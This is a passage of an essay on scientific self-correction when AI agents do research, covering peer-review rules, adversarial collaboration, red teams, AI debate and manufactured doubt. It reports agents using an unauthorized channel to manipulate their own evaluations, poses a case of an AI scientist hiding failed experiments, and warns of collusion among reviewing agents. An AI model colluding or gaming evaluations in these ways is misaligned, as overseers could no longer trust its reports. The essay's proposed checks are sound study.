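Review credits would require anyone who submits papers to review other people's. Operators (the people or organizations that run the agents) would earn credits for adequate reviews and use them to submit papers. If each paper needs three reviews, a company that submits 100 papers must complete 300 reviews, so the number of reviews keeps up with the number of papers. But the company's agents could write those reviews in an afternoon, while a lone researcher with one paper might need several days to write three. And if most operators use the same model, that model will be reviewing its own work. Törnberg recognizes that credits may encourage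 superficial reviews, collusion and barriers to newcomers. He suggests reviewing the reviews, and choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models.

Independent appeals would let authors and critics contest an editor's decision. Editors, who might be AI agents, would have to record their reasons and would keep their authority only while they performed well. Good performance is hard to define, however. If it means agreeing with other editors, an editor who accepts unpopular work will lose that authority.

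A revisable record would show a paper's current standing separately from the fact that it was published, and link each correction to later work that relies on the mistake. In the October withdrawals, OpenAI could easily trace the sign error to two other papers because it had produced all three. When the dependent papers come from different groups, nobody is responsible for tracing the error, and AI agents may build on a false result for months. A journal could automatically mark every dependent paper as "under review" until its author responds, but an editor should first confirm that the objection is substantive. Otherwise, a dishonest critic could easily cast doubt on dozens of papers with one objection.

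All of this is still untested. Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a not-for-profit experimental journal for AI agents that uses several of these rules, but he presents it as an illustration and reports no results from it. His proposed experiments on AI societies could compare compulsory with voluntary reviewing by giving both groups of agents manuscripts with known errors and counting how many each group finds.

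Those experiments should also look for collusion. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests found an unauthorized way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organized efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. Agents that review one another's papers would have an authorized channel and a similar incentive to manipulate evaluations. An experimenter could check by having people rescore a random sample of papers and seeing whether agents that often review each other give higher scores than the work deserves.

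## Settling disputes through adversarial collaboration and red-team review

Journal rules can require researchers to answer their critics, but an answer doesn't always settle the dispute. Each camp tends to run experiments it expects to support its view, and both can publish favorable results for decades. In an adversarial collaboration, rival camps design a study together and commit to their predictions before seeing the data.

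### How an adversarial collaboration works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote the best-known protocol as an alternative to published replies and rejoinders. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, revised it after trying it themselves. The main steps are:

1. State the disagreement in terms that both sides accept.
2. Derive predictions that conflict. If both theories predict the same result, the study can't help.
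3. Fix the analyses and the meaning of each outcome. Each side names results that would change its mind at least a little, and says how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect.
4. Appoint a neutral arbiter, preferably before the predictions are final, since the arbiter keeps the record of them. The arbiter also controls the data and settles disagreements about procedure.
5. Run the study to agreed deadlines. Expect the first experiment to be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more.
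6. Publish both readings in one paper. If one side withdraws, the arbiter can publish with the other.

Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about a famous puzzle in which students read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Many judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought that some students read "bank tellers and active feminists" as everyone in either group, which is what "friends and colleagues" can mean. He expected the error to disappear with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement," while Kahneman expected it to persist.

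Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. In the first experiment, they also judged an unrelated occupation. The average estimate was 25 for bank tellers and 40 for Hertwig's phrase, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed dropping the unrelated occupation, and the two estimates became almost equal, at 21 and 22. Kahneman proposed adding five other categories and asking students to rank them first, and the error returned, with estimates of 14 and 23.

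The other items on the page mattered more than anyone had expected. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that the error could disappear under some conditions, but they still explained the results differently. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the work, with mixed results, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*.

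Mellers and colleagues called the method new. An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar.

### The Cogitate test of two theories of consciousness

A much larger project, Cogitate, tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself and arises mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays a central part.

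*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each while watching for rare targets. The team scanned 120 participants with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

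| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can software read out what a person sees? | Best at the back, with nothing gained by adding the front | The front as well | It could tell faces from objects in both regions, but which way a face was turned only at the back, apart from a weak and doubtful signal at the front |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front responds in a burst when the picture appears and again when it goes | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration; none of 655 at the front showed the predicted pair of bursts |
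| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Visual areas and the front, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory; an exploratory one found brief links to the front and no lasting ones at the back |

The most serious failure for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. Its defenders can reasonably reply that only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The most serious failure for workspace theory was the lack of a burst of activity in the front of the brain when a picture disappeared. This result is harder to attribute to the equipment, because the front of the brain responded clearly when the same pictures appeared, and other regions responded when they disappeared.

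The criteria for passing were also lenient. Integrated information theory passed the duration test because some information about the pictures lasted, although information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. The study also tested where each theory locates consciousness in the brain, but not the theory's mathematical or computational core. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist can therefore keep the theory by moving its mechanism to another brain region.

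The argument had turned bitter well before publication. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes a low point in September 2023, after the first results were public, when more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and let each camp write its own interpretation. Workspace theorists have since published a separate reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an October 2026 paper that puts much of the blame on the limits of the measurements.

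Christof Koch, who favors integrated information theory, did concede a bet. In 1998 he had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. He admitted defeat in June 2023, and Nautilus connects his concession with the Cogitate results. But the bet was about the state of the field, so Koch could lose it without giving up the theory.

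### Whether anyone changes their mind

Adversarial collaborations seem to change the leading opponents' minds only a little. They work better when a joint study can find out why the two sides got different results. Latham and Erez disagreed about whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals. They ran experiments together and traced most of the conflict to their instructions, because Erez had assigned goals curtly while Latham had explained the reasons for them. In 2023 Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth, with Mellers again mediating, resolved a dispute over whether happiness stops rising with income. They found that it does, but only among the unhappiest fifth of people.

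Both disputes concerned a pattern in data, whereas the consciousness theorists disagree about what consciousness is, which no single experiment was likely to settle. Cogitate still gave outsiders a new list of failed predictions that both camps had made in advance. The camps also continued to cooperate. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same theories in monkeys and mice, and its co-authors include leading supporters of both.

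To find out whether a project worked, an organizer should therefore survey its audience, for example by asking fifty researchers from neighboring fields to estimate the probability of each theory before and after the study. If their estimates hardly change, the predictions were probably too weak.

Adversarial collaboration is slow. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* dates the first planning meeting to March 2018, seven years before the paper appeared, and the pandemic explains only part of the delay.

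### Paying people to find errors

Someone can find many mistakes by checking the data, without proposing a rival theory. In red-team review, researchers or funders assign people, and usually pay them, to look for faults. FORRT's *Red Teams* traces the name to military exercises in which one group attacks and another defends. Governments can also set up red teams for political ends, so it matters who picks the members and whether they publish what they find.

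*The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) describes a small trial. Five reviewers with different expertise each received $200 to spend three weeks on a psychology manuscript that was ready for submission, with full access to its data, materials and code. They filed 107 reports. A neutral arbiter, Ruben Arslan, reduced these to 18 separate critical issues, five of them major, including two unknown limitations of a key experimental manipulation. The organizers also gave $660 to charity, based on how serious the issues were. The trial cost $1,660, or about $92 per issue, not counting Arslan's time. The authors held the paper back and began a new study.

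That was one manuscript, and its authors had volunteered it. ERROR, a program that Malte Elson at the University of Bern started with colleagues in 2024, applies the idea to influential published papers. Horizons (2024) reports that the program started with a budget of 250,000 Swiss francs. Authors who submit a paper get 250 francs, and whoever finds a mistake gets between 250 and 2,000. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports a plan for 100 reviews in four years, or 2,500 francs per paper on that budget. Authors have to agree to the review, and *The ERROR project* says that they and the reviewers both get bonuses even when the review turns up minor errors. This gives authors a reason to cooperate, but those who suspect a serious problem in their own work will probably decline.

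In January 2025, ERROR reported a major error affecting a core conclusion of one paper and recommended a correction. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* interviews the author and the reviewer from an earlier case, in which the review found errors but the journal's editor saw no need to correct them. Paying for criticism therefore doesn't guarantee what Longino calls uptake.

Whether the money is well spent depends on how much harm undetected errors do. *ERЯOR*, by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, proposes counting later grants that build on flawed research and the better ideas neglected meanwhile. If one paper in 20 had an error serious enough to cause such losses, finding each one would cost 50,000 francs, which is cheap if it stops even one large project from going wrong. In medicine, the harm can reach patients. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials*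 (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes an initiative whose first two audits found 139 research integrity violations. Some 26 clinical guidelines and 94 systematic reviews had cited the flawed trials.

A bounty open to everyone is more vulnerable to low-quality AI-written reports than a hired team is. Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws, and *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) found that Google received more high-value reports after it raised its rewards. But MakePlans, a booking-software firm, explains in *Bug bounty* that it closed its program because of low-quality reports, many of them automated or written by AI.

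If a report costs $1 to generate and a valid one earns $100, sending one is profitable whenever it has more than a 1% chance of being valid. Organizers may then have to read nearly 100 bad reports for each good one. Requiring a $10 deposit, which the sender loses if the report is invalid, raises the threshold to 10%. Organizers should return the deposit for a serious objection that turns out to be wrong, or they will discourage dissent along with spam.

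### AI systems that look for errors

AI can also check papers for mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on papers from leading AI conferences and found an average of 5.9 objective mistakes per paper at NeurIPS in 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most were minor. The checker looked only for things like wrong formulas, calculations and tables, so it could miss a false assumption shared by a whole field. The experts' review also provides little evidence of how many mistakes the checker missed.

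Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether models could find more serious problems, using papers that their authors had withdrawn. They think AI should check manuscripts for critical errors and leave full reviews to people. This seems wise, because an author can verify a specific error but can only argue with an overall judgment. The study used other AI models to score the results, but those models only had to compare each answer with a known problem, which reduces the risk of scoring errors.

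*Gemini Scientific Peer Reviews*, a project from late 2026, places AI reviews of published papers alongside the human referees' reports. Repeated AI reviews gave nearly identical scores, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1. But consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate, because a reviewer can repeat the same mistake, and the AI saw only the main text, not supplementary files or outside data. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a 2026 talk, calls numerical verification the hard frontier and points out that a program can run without supporting the paper's claim. For now, AI checkers seem most useful as a first pass before review by a human red team that has the data.

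### Debate between AI systems

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie, because the honest debater can point the judge to the false step.

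Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories the judges had not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one, and AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found the same year that the benefit was less consistent when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Scientific disputes might be closer to this second case, with debaters who reason better than the judge but have no hidden text to quote.

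In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges were 4–10% more accurate after hearing two AI advisers debate than after consulting one. On COVID-19, debate helped people with mainstream beliefs more than it helped skeptics. The right answers in this experiment were the ones most scientists accept, so the experiment can't show whether debate would help a judge recognize that a consensus is wrong.

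A dishonest debater can also spread a false argument over so many steps that nobody can find the bad one. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in which one debater breaks a claim into parts, the other gives a probability for each part, and the first then chooses a probability to dispute. They proved that an honest debater can win with roughly as much computing as the opponent if small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Many real scientific arguments may not meet that condition.

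Debate alone is therefore a poor way to decide between an AI consensus and its critics. It could still show exactly where they disagree, and an experiment could then test that point.

### An AI consensus against a human minority

Suppose most AI systems in a field agree that a protein causes a disease, while four clinicians think it is only a by-product. If the AI systems are right, a drug that blocks the protein should help. A funder wants the two sides to test that prediction together.

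The clinicians should state the minority view themselves. An AI critic, though easier to arrange, may leave out their best argument because nobody ever published it. AI can help with the drafting as long as the clinicians approve every word. As a check, each side could summarize the other's position and revise the summary until the other side accepts it.

When one side of a dispute is a consensus among AI models, no particular person naturally speaks for it. The organizer could ask several models the same questions many times, record the answers, and keep those exact versions of the models. Otherwise, an updated model trained on the results may give the impression that AI had predicted them all along. A person who relies on the AI view should also sign its predictions, so that someone is accountable for them.

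The AI side may not learn from losing. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that AI agents struggle to learn from evidence, and Li and colleagues found that models revised their theories about as much after correct predictions as after wrong ones. Before the trial, an organizer can test for this in a way that is impossible with people, by giving one copy of the model an invented report in which the drug works and another copy a report in which it fails. If both copies are then equally confident that the protein causes the disease, the real trial won't change the AI view, and the organizer should find out why before paying for it.

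Neither side should control the instruments. An independent laboratory can run the trial, hide which patients got the drug, and publish in advance its rules for discarding data. Both sides should see the raw measurements. This separation is hard to achieve even with good intentions. In principle, Cogitate kept the theorists away from data collection, yet ARC-COGITATE lists Melanie Boly both as a proponent of integrated information theory and as the head of one of the sites that recorded from electrodes.

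Both sides need to put numbers on their predictions, because a vague prediction limits how much a side can gain if it is right as well as how much it can lose if it is wrong. Suppose the funder gives the AI view a 95% chance of being correct, or odds of 19 to 1. The AI side says the drug has a 90% chance of reducing symptoms by at least a third, and the clinicians say 20%. If the drug fails, that result was eight times as likely on the clinicians' view (80% against 10%), so the odds fall to 19/8, or about 2.4 to 1, and the AI view still has a 70% chance. A second independent failure would reduce it to 23%. But if the clinicians had said only that the drug might well help some patients, which amounts to a 70% chance of success, the first failure would have left the AI view at 86%.

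The arbiter should be a person whom both sides trust. An AI arbiter from the same family as the models on one side may favor their assumptions over the clinicians'. In ten close calls, such as whether to exclude a patient who missed a dose, a fair arbiter, equally likely to rule for either side, would side with the AI on seven or more about 17% of the time. An arbiter who favored the AI in 70% of close calls would do so about 65% of the time, and each ruling might look reasonable on its own. If the organizer wants AI help with arbitration, they can first present the same invented disputes twice, with the labels "AI consensus" and "minority" swapped, and check that the rulings don't change. This test catches deference to a label but not shared assumptions, so the AI should also come from a different model family, and a person should make the final ruling.

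The four clinicians may also give up years of other work for one such study, while an AI system can take part in fifty at once. The funder should pay for the clinicians' time and let them choose which prediction to test first.

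## Protecting dissent without sheltering manufactured doubt

Joint studies and paid reviews can settle a dispute if both sides want to know the answer, but a company whose product is under suspicion may be better off if nobody finds out. Manufactured doubt is dissent that someone produces or promotes to delay action or protect an interest, rather than to find out what is true. Unlike a sincere but worthless theory, it may not be believed by its sponsors, and much of the research they use is sound.

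### How the tobacco industry did it

The best-known account of manufactured doubt is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) summarizes and builds on it. In 1953, doctors reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancer. That December, the heads of the big US tobacco companies agreed to counter such research with other research, although their own studies had already linked smoking to health risks. They set up a research committee under a prominent geneticist, and in 1954 it sent a pamphlet of findings favorable to the industry to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

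The tobacco industry funded research and published the results that suited it. It also paid for honest research into other causes of disease. Wilhelm Hueper showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, and tobacco companies supported his work because it gave them something else to blame.

Oreskes and Conway trace similar methods, and some of the same scientists, through later disputes over acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, offered scientists $10,000 for work that contradicted the main international climate assessment. The institute's director replied that competition between ideas is essential to scientific progress. Manufactured doubt is hard to deal with because that principle is true.

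Another method is to demand more certainty than any study can provide. Suppose banning a chemical costs 1 unit and prevents 10 units of harm if the chemical is dangerous. The ban is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 10%. Someone who insists on 99% certainty is in effect treating the harm as barely larger than the cost of the ban, and should have to defend that.

### Misleading people with genuine results

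Weatherall and colleagues added two kinds of agent to Zollman's simulations of scientists choosing between treatments. Policymakers do no research but learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and passes on only those that favor the worse treatment.

Suppose an old treatment helps 50% of patients and a new one helps 55%. An official knows only that the new treatment's rate is either 55% or 45%, and initially sees a 25% chance that it is better than the old one. Each success with the new treatment multiplies the odds that it is better by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same amount.

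Twenty teams each try the new treatment on 10 patients, and 110 of the 200 patients improve. A study counts as unfavorable if fewer than five of its patients improve. Even though the new treatment is better, each study has a 26% chance of being unfavorable. Suppose five studies are unfavorable, and 17 of their 50 patients improve.

| What the official sees | Belief that the new treatment is better |
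|---|---|
| All 20 studies | 95% |
| Four typical studies, with 22 successes in 40 patients | 43% |
| Those four and the five unfavorable ones | 3% |
| Only the five unfavorable ones | 1% |
| Only those five, with a note that none of the other 15 was unfavorable | 84% |

Nobody in this example fabricated or suppressed a result. The official sees the same five studies in the last two rows but reaches opposite conclusions, which shows how much the missing information matters. If the new treatment were worse, about ten of the 20 studies should have been unfavorable, so finding only five is evidence in the treatment's favor.

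Producing more studies doesn't necessarily help. With 200 such studies, an official who still reads four would face a propagandist with about 50 unfavorable ones to send. Larger studies do help, because if the 20 teams had pooled their patients in advance, the combined study would have had only about a 7% chance of finding that most patients failed to improve. At the other extreme, Weatherall and colleagues imagine a propagandist who runs 1,000 studies of one patient each and reports only the roughly 450 failures.

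They also found that slow agreement among scientists can give the propagandist more time to collect misleading results. A long debate may therefore help scientists find the truth while misleading the public, which is a problem for anyone who wants to preserve transient diversity. Reporting all of a field's results together seems a better response than ending the debate early. Journalists can cause a milder version of the problem. When simulated journalists always reported one result from each side, policymakers learned the truth more slowly than when the journalists picked two results at random.

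The simulated officials are more gullible than many real ones, since they treat a propagandist's evidence as a fair sample. But real propagandists are often credentialed scientists, and an official may not know whose evidence has been selected. Weatherall and colleagues accept that the model can't prove what delayed tobacco regulation, but it does show that selective sharing alone could have misled policymakers.

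### Whether anyone can identify harmful dissent

Biddle and Leuschner argue that some dissent slows science down, because researchers have to keep answering the same bad objections and may become afraid to state strong conclusions. They don't think motives are a good test. People who want money or fame often do useful research, and outsiders can rarely prove what someone wants. Instead, they say dissent from a hypothesis is harmful if all of the following are true:

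- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research violates the field's established standards.
- It reduces the risk of a mistake that would hurt producers by accepting more risk to the public.
- Those two risks fall mainly on different people.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, is a good example of manufactured doubt. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harm, while no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to estrogen, even though the chemical is suspected of causing harm because it resembles estrogen. Toxicologists have an explicit standard against choosing such insensitive animals.

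The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann replied in their book *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that no criterion reliably separates bad dissent from good. Furman's review of the book gives their example of a rule against financial interests, which would exclude tobacco scientists but also Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the industry. Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* sets out their objections to Biddle and Leuschner. The third condition misses people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or that childhood vaccines are safe, because they are acting against drug companies' interests. Researchers also often disagree about whether someone has broken a standard.

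In *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust* (2018), De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue instead that giving people good reasons to trust scientists should take priority over targeting dissenters. Peter Duesberg's claims about HIV, for example, did most of their damage in South Africa, where President Mbeki suspected mainstream scientists of racism. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also want policymakers to recognize disputes about values, which more evidence won't settle. Zamora Bonilla (2020), in another review of the book, objects that people judge dissent well enough in practice without a definition that covers every case.

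The dispute over the "hockey stick" graph is a good test of both positions. In 1998 the climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published a graph of past temperatures, based on tree rings and other indirect evidence, that rose sharply in the 20th century. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick argued that bad data and a statistical choice had produced its shape. Biddle and Leuschner think this criticism meets all four conditions, because it discarded a real pattern as noise.

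But the two sides disagreed partly about whether the pattern was noise, and a politician in 2005 could not have settled that by applying the second condition. In a later review, the US National Academy of Sciences expressed high confidence that recent decades were the warmest in 400 years, and less confidence about earlier centuries. It also agreed that the original statistical method could bias such graphs, although the effect here was small. So even dissent that Biddle and Leuschner classify as harmful contained a useful point.

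The Academy's independent review ought to have earned trust, but it didn't end the dispute either. Congressman Joe Barton commissioned a rival report and held hearings based on it. He had earlier sent Mann a letter demanding his funding sources, computer code and research history, and falsely implying that he had the legal power to compel answers. Some of this material, such as the code, should have been public anyway. But falsely threatening to compel answers is wrong whoever is right about tree rings, and people can recognize it without knowing any statistics. Rules about conduct therefore seem more workable than a general test for bad dissent.

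### Cheap contrary papers and persuasive machines

To manufacture doubt, tobacco companies had to find scientists and wait for their results. The AI analysts in Gao and Xiao's experiment cost about $10 each. At that price, a company could order 1,000 analyses of the same data for $10,000 and publish the 50 it liked best. A referee might find nothing wrong with any of the 50, because the deception lies in leaving out the other 950. Even more cheaply, AI can search a whole literature for genuine results that favor a client. Weatherall and colleagues think sharing existing results selectively is often more effective than producing new studies, and harder to detect.

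AI could also deliver the message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On UK policy questions, AI shifted people's views 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters who had chosen and prepared for the issues. In another experiment, AI increased charity donations over a neutral conversation by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

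AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were bad at telling which they had heard. But the effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

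In a field experiment, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into such conversations. Tadepalli (2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*) likewise finds no evidence that AI's success in experiments has carried over to the real world.

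These results are reassuring about voters who rarely discuss a policy with a chatbot, but less so about a legislative aide who asks one to explain the evidence on a chemical, because the aide has sought out the arguments. Manufactured doubt can also work by reaching a few such people at the right moment, so an effect that fades within months may still last long enough to delay a vote.

Requiring AI to tell the truth would help only partly. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could substantially raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories, and that telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote them. But the propagandist in the example above used only accurate information. An AI system that accurately described the five unfavorable studies and omitted the rest would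 pass a check of each claim.

### The Energy Department's climate report

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report by five scientists, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that models overstate the warming and that it would do less economic damage than people commonly believe. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked the five shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the national climate assessment. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report several times in its proposal to withdraw the legal basis for federal climate rules, according to Michigan Public (2025).

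The authors defend the report in their preface. They say they agreed to write it only if no official had editorial control, and that the department kept to that condition. They also say they concentrated on topics that recent assessments had played down or left out. The department invited public comments. On this account, the report was an openly one-sided contribution to a debate that had become too uniform, which a government can reasonably commission.

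More than 85 climate scientists replied with a joint review of over 400 pages, saying the report used evidence selectively and misrepresented research. Environmental groups sued over how the department had organized the work. Lisa Friedman of The New York Times reported that, according to a lawyer for one of the groups, emails released in the case showed political appointees relaying instructions to the researchers. If the lawyer is right, the emails are hard to reconcile with the independence the preface describes.

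On January 30, 2026, a federal judge ruled that the group was an advisory committee and that the department had broken the law requiring such committees to have open meetings and records. *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules* (Smith, 2026) reports that the group had met in secret at least 18 times. The government had already stopped contesting this part of the case (E&E News, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). The department had disbanded the group by then, but the judge left the report in the public record.

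The ruling concerns conduct and doesn't show that any claim in the report is false. The outcome seems about right for dissent too, because readers can still check the arguments and now know more about how the department obtained them. Like the note in the last row of the table, the preface's statement about choosing neglected topics tells readers that they aren't seeing a representative sample. If an agency cites the report as a balanced account of the evidence, its readers lose that warning.

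### When the accusation is the dishonest part

People can also use the charge of manufactured doubt to silence fair criticism. Michael Siegel, a tobacco researcher who had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, criticized anti-smoking groups for overstating the immediate effects of secondhand smoke on the heart. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, Siegel describes how he was accused of taking tobacco money and expelled from an email list on tobacco policy.

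Reviewers can do something similar with good intentions. *The Science Police*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a 2013 paper by the ecologist Mark Vellend that challenged a core belief in conservation biology. A reviewer for *Nature* argued that the paper should meet a higher standard for acceptance because its policy implications were large. It is sensible to want strong evidence before changing a policy, but if journals apply the same standard to publication, the research policymakers see will be skewed toward the consensus.

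An AI developer would have strong reasons to accuse its critics of manufacturing doubt. Suppose researchers report that a company's AI scientist hides failed experiments, and a competitor paid for part of their work. The company could call the criticism a rival's campaign and warn that patients will die if its research is delayed. Biddle and Leuschner's third condition should protect the critics, because they are trying to prevent a producer's mistake from harming the public. But the company would say that it produces cures, so wrongly doubting it also harms the public. The second condition could even work against the critics if the company's systems do most of the field's research and have largely set its standards.

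The company may also own the chatbot that people ask about the dispute. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could influence such disputes by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Outsiders can test for this by giving a model the same complaint about its maker and about a competitor, then comparing how it describes the critics in each case.

### Rules for conduct and disclosure

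Editors, funders and government agencies can apply the following rules without first deciding who is right. The rules should apply equally to defenders of the consensus, dissenters and companies answering their critics.

1. Ask what is missing. Anyone who presents a set of studies should say how they chose them, and anyone who presents an AI analysis should say how many others they ran. AI systems can log every run automatically, so this is easier to require of them than of people. A sponsor could still run more analyses on another account, so important results need a fresh test on new data.
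2. Disclose who paid, who chose the question and who could change or block the text. Readers can then look harder for selection, but a sponsor's identity should not be enough to reject a paper. Hueper was right about asbestos.
3. Decide before the results arrive how much evidence would justify acting, and publish the costs and harms behind that figure. This makes it harder to keep demanding one more study.
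4. Answer a repeated objection once, in public, and link to the answer afterwards. Reopen the question for new evidence or a specific mistake in the answer. Someone other than the criticized party should decide what counts as new.
5. Publish official dissent alongside the report it disputes. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* discusses proposals for expert committees to issue minority reports, much as judges write dissenting opinions. The Energy Department's five authors could have written one for the national assessment, where readers would have seen both positions.
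6. Warn people that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade them with biased or selected information. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that such a warning made people less susceptible, in two studies with 3,208 participants. Simply labeling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive in an experiment that Hedrih (2026) describes in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*.
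7. Punish specific acts, such as inventing data, hiding a sponsor or threatening a researcher. Anyone who accuses a critic of manufacturing doubt should have to name the act and produce evidence of it. They should also have to answer the criticism, since a paid critic may still have found a real mistake.

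## Replacing dominant ideas when AI systems never retire

A field can fund, publish and answer dissent and still keep a wrong idea because the people who believe it have so much influence. That influence ends when they retire or die. The physicist Max Planck thought new scientific ideas usually win because their opponents die rather than change their minds, a claim known as Planck's principle. If Planck was right, AI-led science could lose one of its ways of correcting itself, because an owner can run an AI system indefinitely and train the next system on its output.

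### Whether older scientists resist new ideas

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the principle on Darwin's theory of evolution. According to the blog Nintil, 50 of the 67 scientists they studied accepted the theory within ten years of its publication. The average age was 39.6 among those who accepted it and 48.1 among the holdouts, but age explained less than 10% of the variation. Hektoen International reports that the same research covered 78 scientists and found that age had no influence. On either account age mattered little, and by Nintil's figures three quarters of the scientists accepted the theory within their lifetimes.

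In other cases, the link between age and acceptance of new ideas varies. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. But Nintil also describes a survey of 28 controversies between 1543 and the 1960s, covering almost 4,000 scientists, in which those younger than average were 1.6 times as likely to support the new idea. The link with youth was strongest for Freud's psychoanalysis, and being open to a new idea doesn't mean being right about it.

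Age may affect which ideas scientists use in their work more than which ideas they accept. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2015) examined nearly all biomedical papers since 1946 and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and an experienced last author were the most likely to build on them, which suggests that fields do better by mixing generations than by removing the older one.

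### What happens when a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to a research topic after its leading figure dies. The study started with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

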